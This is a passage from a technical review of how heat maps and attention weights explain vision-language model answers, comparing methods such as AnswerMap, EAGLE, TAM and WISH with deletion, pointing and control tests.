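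DEX-AR's test relies on a similar assumption. Bousselham and colleagues built sentences such as "I see a dog as well as a chair" and labelled phrases like "I see" and "as well as" as filler. DEX-AR's weights for heads and words raised the share of the explanation falling on the expected regions from 45.0% to 95.0%.

Wahba and colleagues found that the assumption is often wrong. For "a" in "a horse", WISH's map marked the horse before the model had written the noun. They call this look-ahead grounding. The effect is plausible, since earlier research on text models had found that their internal vectors contain information about upcoming words.

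They tested it with two measures, using captions that introduce at least two objects. Function-word perturbation (FWP) blanks out the hottest cells in the map of a function word and records the drop $\delta$ in the log-probability of the noun it introduces. It then subtracts the average drop in the same noun when the cells come from the maps of the other function words:

$$\text{FWP}(b)=\delta_{\text{noun}}\big(I_b^{\text{own}}\big)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{t'\in\mathcal F}\delta_{\text{noun}}\big(I_b^{t'}\big)$$

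Here $b$ is the share of cells blanked out and $\mathcal F$ is the set of other function words. In "A woman leads a horse", suppose that blanking out the cells for the second "a" lowers the log-probability of "horse" by 1.2, and blanking out those for the first "A" lowers it by 0.4. FWP is then $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$. A method that gives every word the same map would score zero.

Function-word segmentation (FWS) is the Soft-IoU of a function word's map with the mask of the object the word introduces, minus the map's average Soft-IoU with the masks of the other objects introduced in the caption. The table gives averages over the six models for 2,984 nouns in PASCAL VOC. It also includes an ordinary deletion test on the function word.

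| Method | Deletion, function word itself | FWP, averaged over $b$ | FWS (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.26 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Relevancy propagation | 1.33 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| DEX-AR | 1.32 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| TAM | 1.03 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| WISH | 1.57 | 0.52 | 2.68 |

FWP was positive for every method, including raw attention, so the effect does not depend on how WISH builds its maps. For WISH, removing the regions for a noun's own function word left the noun's probability at about 59% of what it was when the regions for the other function words were removed. TAM and DEX-AR scored lowest because their maps changed little from one function word to the next. TAM's maps were sometimes empty, which counted as zero. WISH scored highest on five of the six models for each measure, but on LLaVA-1.5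 its FWP was 0.19, below the 0.32 of relevancy propagation.

This is good evidence that the maps at function words often point to the coming object, but weaker evidence that the word "a" depends on that object. FWP measures the effect on the noun, and the model may be collecting information for "horse" while it writes "a". The deletion test measures the effect on "a", but blanking out up to 90% of an image could make almost any word less likely, and there is no score for random regions. A more direct test would check whether removing only the horse from the photograph makes "a" less likely than removing an equally large area elsewhere does.

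The two sides also define function words somewhat differently. Wahba and colleagues include prepositions and numerals, which Li and colleagues left out because they express location and quantity. Nobody would expect a blank map for "three" in "three children". Each of the four types (articles and similar words, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals) counts equally in the averages, so the figures aren't results for "a" and "the" alone.

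Even so, a blank map may be wrong for an article. If the model relies on the horse when it writes "a", Func-IoU penalizes a faithful map and rewards an empty one. TAM's subtraction could also make the map for "horse" worse by removing evidence that the map for "a" had correctly shown. FWS has the opposite bias, because it rewards a map for marking the object about to be named, whether or not the model used it.

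*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) includes a case where the expected region was misleading. The study tests whether the heat maps of models that match images with text mark an object before the sentence names it. For a sentence about a woman bathing a baby, the expected target at the verb was the baby, but the best model's map marked the woman. This fitted the words the model had received, because "the woman bathed" without an object normally means that she bathed herself. Once the sentence mentioned the baby, the map marked the baby.

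## Regions an answer needs and regions that suffice for it

Suppose a photograph shows two cats, and a VLM answers "yes" to "Is there a cat?" with a probability of 0.98. If we hide either cat, the probability falls only to 0.96. If we hide both, it falls to 0.10. Occlusion hides one region at a time, so each cat gets a score of only 0.02 and no region appears important.

A region is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when given only that region. In this photograph, neither cat is necessary by itself, but the two together are, and each cat is probably sufficient. For a question such as "Is the cat to the left of the dog?", both animals are necessary and neither is sufficient by itself.

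Deletion tests measure necessity by hiding more and more regions, and insertion tests measure sufficiency by revealing more and more. Neither property fully establishes which regions the model used in the intact picture. Suppose the picture shows two cats and either one is enough for the answer. The model may have used only the left cat, though the right one is also sufficient. Hiding the left cat would not reveal this, because the model could then answer from the right one.

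Redundancy of this kind may be common. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) starts from the observation that open VLMs lose very little accuracy on a widely used hallucination benchmark when a substantial share of the image tokens is missing. The remaining tokens may repeat what the missing ones held, or the questions may need little from the image. Removing all the tokens would help distinguish these explanations, since accuracy should fall sharply only if the model needs the image.

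### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* builds its heat map from sufficiency. The method cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips and shows the model each strip alone, with the question whether the thing in the user's query is present there. It then takes the logits $z$ for "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply, converts them into a probability of "yes" for each strip, and multiplies the probabilities of the row and the column that cross in a cell:

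$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the query is "the player", and the model gives 0.9 to the row containing the player and 0.8 to the column. The cell where they cross scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These products are scores rather than probabilities that the player is in the cell, because the model never receives a cell by itself.

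An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, one for each strip, compared with 65 for occlusion. With Qwen3-VL-4B, each map took 0.41 seconds instead of 1.80, while reading the attention weights of one layer took 0.07 seconds. The method needs only the probabilities of the first token, so it also works on closed models whose interface returns them. *AnswerMap* demonstrates this on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol with the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank." The 8 × 8 map spread over two trucks in the same rows. A more detailed map, which took 58 runs, narrowed to the right truck.

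The more detailed map is the product of the maps from several grids. A 3 × 3 grid and a 5 × 5 grid together also take 16 runs. Because their boundaries fall in different places, they divide each side of the image into seven parts, while every strip stays wide enough for the model to recognize things in it.

### The pointing test and the deletion test

*AnswerMap* tests its maps in two ways, neither using human labels. The first prompts the model to point at the thing in the query and checks whether the map has a high value there. On 800 object descriptions from RefCOCOg, a set of phrases that each pick out one object in a photograph, the map ranked the cell with the model's point above a random cell 82% of the time. The figure was 85% for the combined 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids, 66% for relevancy propagation and 65% for occlusion. Attention weights from the best of the model's 36 layers scored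 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The second test greys out the 8 highest-scored of the 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that changed.

| Method that chose the cells | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes-or-no questions |
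|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Relevancy propagation | 36.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| TAM | 33.2 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Blurring the cells instead of greying them out hardly changed the TextVQA figures. Every method with any success did better on TextVQA than on GQA, probably because the words on a sign usually appear in only one place in the picture. On GQA, hiding even the best choice of cells left most answers unchanged.

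AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small, at most 18 of the 400 questions on TextVQA. On three other models, the two methods were within a point of each other: 51.1% and 50.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% and 45.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B, and 50.4% and 50.0% for InternVL3.5-8B. In this test, the evidence supports AnswerMap more as a substitute for occlusion that takes less compute than as a better method. Still, a map built from sufficiency can find necessary regions as well as one built by removing cells.

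Deleting a region can change the model's answer even when the model didn't need that region. *AnswerMap* also blanked out the whole image to find the questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly without it. Deleting the map's region still changed 22.0% of these answers, while deleting a random region changed 2.4%. On the questions that did need the image, deleting the map's region changed 57.4% of answers. When the model didn't need the image, the rest of the picture probably misled it. For example, it may have read a different sign once the right one was gone.

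Neither test shows the model the marked region alone, so neither checks whether that region is sufficient for the original answer. The nearest experiment added a close-up of the region to the full image. Accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions rose from 91.6% to 92.4% with this close-up, but fell to 89.0% with a close-up of a random region instead. The close-up of the marked region corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, while the random one corrected 38%, or about five fewer answers.

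### Locating a thing and answering from it

The pointing test and the strips both test where the model locates a thing. Agreement between them is good evidence that the model is consistent about locations, but little evidence of what caused an answer. A model that answered "clay" because of a banner would still point to the ground when asked to locate the court, and say "yes" to the strips that contain it, so the map would pass the test even though it missed the banner.

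The method doesn't use the model's answer to make the map. When the user asks a question, the prompt for each strip contains it word for word, and the model has to treat it as a request to look for whatever the question is about. The map is therefore the same whether the model answers "clay" or "grass". Attention rollout has the same weakness.

A heat map can have a sharp, high peak even when the model did not need the image to answer. *AnswerMap* argues that its design guarantees reliance on the image, because all strips come with the same question, so a general tendency to say "yes" raises the whole map and cannot move its peak. This is true of the map, but the model may still have produced its answer from the words of the question alone. The map's highest value did not predict whether the model needed the image for its answer (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Among answers in general,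 however, deleting the region was more likely to change the answer when the peak was higher. On TextVQA, the deletion changed 44.3% of answers in the third of cases with the lowest peaks and 64.2% in the third with the highest.

Strips are also unusual inputs. Cutting a square photograph into eight rows makes each strip eight times as wide as it is high, a shape some VLMs cannot process without distortion. On 296 RefCOCOg examples, the NSS at the model's own point was 0.75 with two strips in each direction, 1.46 with six and 1.14 with eight. With 40 strips, each at most 13 pixels thick, it fell to 0.22. The model can no longer recognize the content of such thin strips, so its "no" reflects the cut more than the content. The combined 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids scored 1.50, which suggests that wider strips are safer.

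### Two cats on a diagonal

A product of rows and columns can represent only some arrangements. If one cat is at the top left of a 2 × 2 grid and the other at the bottom right, both rows and both columns contain a cat. With a probability of 0.9 for each strip, the map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.81 & 0.81\\0.81 & 0.81\end{pmatrix}$$

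The two empty corners are as hot as the cats. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limit. Multiplying several grids does not remove it, because the result is still one row profile times one column profile. The problem disappears if the cats sit side by side. In one GPT-6-sol example, two keyboards in the same row were both hot, with no heat between them.

The method therefore handles redundant evidence, where occlusion fails, only when the copies share a row or column. A simple fix would be to run the model afterwards on each hot block alone and drop the blocks in which it detects nothing. For the two cats, this would take four more runs.

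Strips are harder to use when the model has to combine evidence from different parts of the picture. To tell that a cat is to the left of a dog, a model needs to see both animals, but if they stand on a diagonal, a narrow strip may contain only one of them. Every strip could then get a "no" even though the model easily answers the question from the full picture.

### Blank, swapped and shifted controls

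*AnswerMap* ran two controls on the pointing test, keeping the model's point fixed and changing only the image the strips came from. With a blank image, the NSS was 0.00 and the AUC 0.500, exactly the chance levels. The design almost guarantees this result, because identical strips get identical probabilities and so produce a flat map. The control therefore rules out little beyond a mistake in the code or a preference of the model for certain strips regardless of content.

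The swapped image, a more demanding control, used strips from another example's photograph, and agreement with the model's point fell to about chance. The average position of the swapped map's heat was 0.224 of the image's diagonal from the model's point, compared with 0.130 for the proper map and 0.189 for the centre of the image. Centre bias therefore does not explain the proper maps' agreement with the model's point, because it would have lifted the swapped maps above chance too.

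These controls change the image but not the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. The maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Such a map cannot explain anything the model learned in training, though it may look convincing because it traces the edges in the picture.

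A method has to pass both kinds of check, since a map could depend on the image but not the model, or the reverse. Random weights would be a weak test of AnswerMap because a model with them cannot recognize anything. Its replies about strips would be arbitrary, so the map would almost certainly change. Maps from a different trained VLM would make a better control. If deleting the regions in InternVL's maps changed Qwen's answers as often as deleting those in Qwen's own maps, Qwen's maps would show where the relevant text is, which any competent model can find, rather than anything specific to Qwen.

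The random control in the deletion test could also be stricter. The hottest cells of a row-by-column product tend to form a solid block, and removing one usually does more damage than removing the same area in scattered pieces. A block of the same shape elsewhere in the image would be a fairer comparison than randomly chosen cells.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses controls of this sort for medical VLMs. It compares a heat map's overlap with the box around a finding to its overlap with a shifted box, a random box far away and a box of random size. It also compares the map with radiologists' outlines. Finally, it hides each of the 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid in turn to see whether the highest-scored patches affect the output. Every VLM failed at least one of these three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them, so a heat map can pass the tests on such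 images. But the patch test hides only one patch at a time, so a VLM that can recognize a finding from any one of several patches could fail it even if its map is right.

### EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced EAGLE, which searches for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. It first divides the image into about 64 irregular regions that follow the edges of objects. Let $V$ be the set of all regions, $S$ a selection of them, and $y_i$ the words to explain. EAGLE scores the selection by

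$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \big(1 - p(y_i \mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

where the question and the preceding words stay fixed. The first sum is high if the selected regions are sufficient, and the second is high if the answer fails without them.

Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so EAGLE builds one up a region at a time, always adding the region that raises $F$ the most. In the photograph of the two cats, suppose the left cat alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Since hiding it leaves 0.96, its score is 0.95 + (1 − 0.96) = 0.99, and EAGLE would probably choose it first. Adding the right cat raises the score to 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88, far more than adding any piece of background would. The search therefore ranks both cats at the top, wherever they are in the picture.

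The colours of the map may still be wrong. EAGLE gives the first region the highest value, then gives each later region the value of the one before it minus the change in $F$ that the later region brought. The second cat raised $F$ by 0.89, so its value would be 0.89 below the first cat's. The next region, a piece of background, changes $F$ very little, so its value would be about the same as the second cat's. The map would therefore show the second cat as no more important than the background. The rule works if each added region matters less than the one before, as Chen and colleagues intend, but they note that this may not hold strictly for VLMs, and redundant evidence is one case where it fails. Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the regions, so they would not detect the error.

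The search is slow. With 64 regions, it tests 64 candidates for first place, 63 for second and so on, 2,080 in all, and the formula requires two altered images for each. A map for a caption by Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 436 seconds, compared with 63 for the adapted iGOS++ of Xing and colleagues. But EAGLE needs no gradients, and it used 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 97 for iGOS++.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with only half of the formula. The table gives their results for captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with iGOS++ for comparison. The scores are areas under the curve of the words' probabilities, without the usual scaling between a blank and an intact image.

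| Search for | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient regions only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessary regions only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| Adapted iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |

Searching only for sufficient regions nearly matched the full method on insertion but did worse than iGOS++ on deletion. A ranking that quickly restores a caption can therefore be poor at identifying which regions the caption needs, even when it comes from a thorough search. AnswerMap's good deletion results thus seem to be due to the questions it used. In TextVQA, the text that suffices for an answer usually appears only once in the image, whereas a caption describes a whole scene, which can support the same words in more ways.

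The full method's lead in both columns is less informative because its search, like that of iGOS++, optimizes nearly the same quantities that the two tests measure. The lead was also smaller for answers to questions. On MMVP with the same model, EAGLE scored 0.782 on insertion and 0.700 on deletion, and iGOS++ scored 0.739 and 0.721. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model producing much of each answer by reasoning and from its knowledge of language.

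To measure that part, they follow each word's probability as the regions return in order of rank, and add up how far it lies above its lowest value:

$$I_t = \sum_{r}\Big(p_t(r) - \min_{j} p_t(j)\Big)$$

Here $p_t(r)$ is the probability of word $t$ when the first $r$ regions are visible. If the probability of "clay" goes from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5. Comparing only the first and last steps would suggest that the image made no difference. A word whose probability stays at 0.9 throughout has a sum of zero, and presumably comes from the text. A weakness of the measure is that the sum is also high when the probability fluctuates because the partly empty images look strange.

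### Regions behind a false "yes"

Searching for necessary regions is also useful when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered incorrectly about whether an object was in a photograph, and looked for regions whose removal would correct the answer. LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the mistake to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 had missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognized it once the head of the fork was removed.

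*AnswerMap* reports a similar experiment on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present. The model said "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of these answers were false. The map's highest value separated correct from false answers fairly well. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the correct answer 83% of the time. *AnswerMap* attributes this to the absence of the object, which leaves no region for the map to highlight strongly.

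The deletion results complicate this explanation. Removing the map's region changed 41.0% of the correct answers and 69.5% of the false ones, while removing a random region changed 1.4% and 11.2%. False answers are evidently less stable in general, but most of them still depended on a particular part of the picture that the map had found. A false "yes" may often be a misreading of something visible, like the surfboard, in which case the low peak would mean that the resemblance was weak. The other 59.0% of correct answers did not change, so a model can often still recognize an object, or guess its presence, after an eighth of the image is removed.

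### When no single attended region is necessary

Redundancy also complicates the dispute over attention weights. According to *AnswerMap*, a 2026 study by Song, Wang and colleagues, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input and that often no single attended region is necessary. Wahba and colleagues similarly report that, in earlier work, attention identified necessary regions in some settings but failed to reflect what the model relied on in others.

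If no attended region is necessary by itself, the model may have ignored all of them, or it may have used several that could replace one another. In the photograph of the two cats, a model that attends to both and relies on both would give the same answer when either cat is removed. Removing all the attended regions together helps distinguish these cases. If the answer still does not change, the model probably did not need them.

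The deletion test in *AnswerMap* removes several regions at once. On TextVQA, greying out the eight most attended cells changed more answers than greying out random cells, but on GQA it did not. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a study of three open VLMs, concludes that attention is causally necessary. This conclusion is compatible with the finding of Song, Wang and colleagues, because a model may need to attend to at least one of several regions without needing any particular one.

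*Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted the images given to VLMs and traced the effect of individual visual tokens on the output. Several models had tokens with a large effect, but these tokens did not consistently lie on the object the question was about. Some of them may hold information about the surroundings that the model uses. Others may hold information about the object itself, which the vision encoder had spread to neighbouring patches. A token can therefore be necessary for an answer even if the image region at its position is not. Testing whether an answer needs an object requires hiding the object in the image before the encoder processes it.

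## Models that attend to the right region and answer wrongly

Suppose a VLM wrongly answers "grass" to the question about the clay court, but its heat map correctly marks the ground. The vision encoder may have failed to capture the colour of the ground, or the language model may have failed to use the colour the encoder captured. The map would look the same either way. If wrong answers often come with well-placed maps, a well-placed map is little reason to trust an answer.

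### Attention to the evidence, layer by layer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked attention weights through the layers of several VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average text token received more attention than the average visual token in every layer, but the image's share of attention grew with depth. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that, in the examples shown, contained the answer.

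To find out whether this also happens when the answer is wrong, Liu and colleagues used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. For every layer, they compared the average attention on visual tokens inside and outside the boxes, separately for correct and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, the tokens inside the boxes received much more attention than those outside, whether the answer was correct or wrong. They call attending to the evidence but answering wrongly "seeing but not believing" and write that it happens often.

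They rely on averages, however, and do not count the wrong answers for which the model attended mainly to the evidence. Suppose that tokens inside the box receive five times as much attention as the others in a third of the wrong answers, and the same amount in the rest. Average attention would still be more than twice as high inside the box as outside it, even though the model showed no preference for the evidence in most of the wrong answers.

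The examples include answers that name something absent from the image, answers that are only partly correct, and refusals to answer. In one example, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text. The refusals are harder to interpret because the prompt included an instruction for the model to say it could not answer if the image contained no relevant evidence.

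### Highlighting the evidence for the model

If a model attends to the evidence but does not use it, making the evidence more prominent might help. Liu and colleagues first looked for the layers whose attention best matched the boxes, using 100 examples from TextVQA. They scored each layer by how often a random patch inside the box received more attention than a random patch outside it, and kept the top tenth, which was 3 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On four tests of reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics, the patch inside the box received more attention 85.2% of the time in the selected layers, compared with 59.4% in the first half of the layers and 50% by chance.

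They then averaged the attention of these layers, removed isolated hot patches, smoothed the result into a map $\tilde e$ and used it to darken the rest of the image:

$$\hat I = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\big)\,I$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pixel with a map value of 1 keeps its full brightness and a pixel with a value of 0 keeps half. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over the four tests.

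| Model | Source of the attention map | Original image | Highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Same model | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Same model | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
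| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

Accuracy rose for every model, by 5.7 points on average. But four of the eight models received highlights made from another model's attention, because extracting their own took too much memory. One of these four, LLaVA-NeXT, had the largest gain, 11.1 points. This gain shows that LLaVA-NeXT answers better when a stronger model marks the relevant region, but it doesn't show where LLaVA-NeXT itself had attended.

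The prompt for the highlighted images also included a new instruction, "Only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region". In tests where most answers are words in the picture and only exact matches count, that instruction could raise the score by itself. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that told the models to focus on the most relevant evidence, and it changed accuracy by less than a point, but it did not restrict the answer to words in the picture. A better control would keep the new prompt and highlight an equally large region elsewhere in the image.

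### Sharp attention and correct answers

People may also trust a heat map because it is sharp, with one compact hot spot instead of scattered patches. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens in each layer and measured the spread of the resulting map by its entropy:

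$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the share of the attention that falls on patch $s$. $H$ is 0 when one patch receives all the attention, and log 576, or about 6.4, when LLaVA-1.5 spreads it evenly over its 576 patches. The second measure takes the most attended patches that together hold 30% of the attention and counts the separate clusters they form.

Across 3,090 questions, answer correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with entropy. Of these questions, 1,000 came from POPE and asked whether an object is present, 2,000 asked about counting and positions, and 90 were open-ended.

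This is strong evidence against using sharpness as a sign of a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about well-placed maps, because neither measure accounts for where the attention falls. A map focused on a blank wall can be as sharp as one focused on the dog the question asks about.

Mann and colleagues also examined individual cases, which show more directly where attention fell. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" The 15% is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that in most wrong answers attention was not tightly clustered on the relevant object.

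In another example, PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the dog had a red one. The model's attention was tightly focused on the dog, but not necessarily on the collar, so it is unclear whether the model misread the collar or missed it.

### How attended patches can matter when sharpness does not

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models therefore relied on information in those patches, although how their attention was distributed did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

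These results are compatible because the correlation is measured across different questions, while the masking test compares answers to the same questions with and without certain patches. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly whether its attention is sharp or scattered. Sharpness then has no correlation with correctness. If hiding the most attended patches lowers accuracy to 60% in both cases, the model still depended on those patches.

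But Mann and colleagues do not report accuracy with a random 30% of patches masked. Masking that much of an image usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so the experiment does not show how much more the attended patches matter than others. They also report no masking result for Qwen2-VL.

The correlation may also be near zero because POPE mixes questions about present and absent objects. Attention should fall on the object when the model correctly answers "yes", but there is no object to attend to when it correctly answers "no". If correct "yes" answers go with sharp maps and correct "no" answers with scattered ones, the two effects could cancel out. In *AnswerMap*, maps for correct "yes" answers tended to have higher peaks than maps for false "yes" answers, which fits this explanation, though these maps do not come from attention weights.

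### Signals that predicted correct answers

Mann and colleagues compared attention with several other signals on the POPE questions. The table gives each signal's AUROC, the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and clusters of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
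| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Margin of the correct answer inside the model | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on internal vectors, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. Here it learned to predict from one layer's vector whether the model's answer was correct. Mann and colleagues chose the layer using separate questions, so the choice did not inflate the final scores. To compute the margin in the third row, one converts a layer's vector into logits for words and takes the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. This requires knowing the correct answer, so the margin cannot be used to warn a user of a wrong answer to a new question.

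Sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation. When all ten agreed, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time.

The probe's advantage depends on the task. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper, also tested the probe on VQA v2 and TextVQA. The probe beat the probability of the answer in only three of six comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQA v2, for example, the probe scored 0.795, against 0.892 for the probability of the answer. The two papers also report different scores for PaliGemma's probe on another benchmark, LLaVA-Bench: 0.834 in the first paper and 0.738 in the companion paper.

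Attention weights do contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but it lies in patterns across layers that a person could hardly read from a heat map. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on LLaVA-1.5's full attention maps from all 32 layers, 18,432 numbers per question, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.620 for a linear probe on the vector in the model's last layer. A classifier given only 11 summary measures of the maps, such as entropy and the number of clusters, was right just 52 to 55% of the time.

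A probe can also read information that the model does not use. Mann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by switching off the five internal units most important to the probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell by 2 percentage points, a net loss of four correct answers, while switching off five random units did not change accuracy. In PaliGemma, switching off the top ten units lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

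All three models are small by current standards, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues say that attention might be more closely tied to correctness in larger models. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that highlighting still helped the larger ones, but that result does not show whether sharpness predicts correctness.

### Attention sinks

Sharp attention can also come from sink tokens, which draw a lot of attention without affecting the answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) examines them as "visual attention sinks". Because an attention head's weights sum to one, the head must put weight somewhere even when nothing in the image or text is relevant to it. It can put that weight on a sink with little effect, as long as the vector it takes from the sink adds almost nothing.

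*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) reports that earlier studies found the same few visual tokens attract attention regardless of the image, even when it is blank. The paper used relevancy propagation instead of raw attention weights and found that a few image tokens still dominated, in much the same pattern even for meaningless images and questions. It concludes that a model's reliance on these tokens makes hallucinations more likely. If so, not all of these tokens are harmless, and testing whether one affects the answer requires removing it.

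Sinks may explain an apparent conflict between two findings about LLaVA-1.5. Mann and colleagues found that its attention sharpened abruptly at layer 2 and then changed little for 28 layers. Liu and colleagues found no clear spatial pattern in the early layers and a focus on the evidence in the later ones. Entropy would be equally low whether attention concentrated on a sink or on the evidence, so the sharpening at layer 2 may have been attention concentrating on sinks.

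Sinks may also explain why methods that filter the map do better. Liu and colleagues replaced any patch more than ten times as hot as all its neighbours with the average of those neighbours. They attributed such patches to textures that resemble the evidence, but some could be sinks. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. A direct check is to compute a map for a blank image with the same question. Any patch that is hot in both maps is probably hot for some reason other than the picture's content.

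### Sorting answers by correctness and focus

Xing and colleagues took 100 random samples and sorted the models' answers by whether they were correct and whether the heat map marked a plausible region, as judged by eye. All four combinations occurred, even among LLaVA-1.5's answers to counting questions, where it sometimes counted wrongly although the heat map marked the relevant objects.

The models usually answered questions about the whole scene correctly and with plausible maps. On questions about reasoning and spatial relations, they often answered wrongly even when the map marked the right region. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible maps than LLaVA-1.5 on most kinds of question but was not always more accurate. Cambrian counted well, though its maps often marked regions that people would not have chosen.

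The adapted iGOS++ method makes these maps by searching for regions that weaken the given answer when blurred, so they give better evidence of what a wrong answer depended on than attention weights do. If blurring the right objects weakens a wrong count, the model was probably using those objects and misinterpreting them. In other cases the map shows the mistake. When asked for the colour of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yellow", and the map marked the pistil instead of the petals.

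The sorting depends on judgements of plausibility, and the 100 samples include only about 20 for each of the five kinds of question. All the combinations occur, but the differences between models and between kinds of question are uncertain.

### Two kinds of failure in spotting differences

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models about the differences between pairs of nearly identical photographs. They made the 3,000 pairs by recolouring, removing or moving objects, so they knew exactly what had changed. Some pairs have one difference and others have two to five.

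Comparing attention maps with TAM's maps for the words in the answers revealed two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model barely attends to the changed region and seems to guess. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the changed region but describes it wrongly. For example, it might attend to a recoloured car and write that the car has moved. An attention map would reveal only perceptual blindness.

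Lv and colleagues believe that the second kind is common because models detect differences better than they explain them. GLM-4.5V detected that the images differed in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3 out of 100 for how well its reasoning matched the actual changes. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since detecting a change is easier than identifying it. GLM-4.5V scored 69.6 for naming the changed objects and 69.4 for naming the type of change, so about two thirds of the gap already appears in identifying the changes, before any reasoning about them. The model may have detected a change without identifying it.

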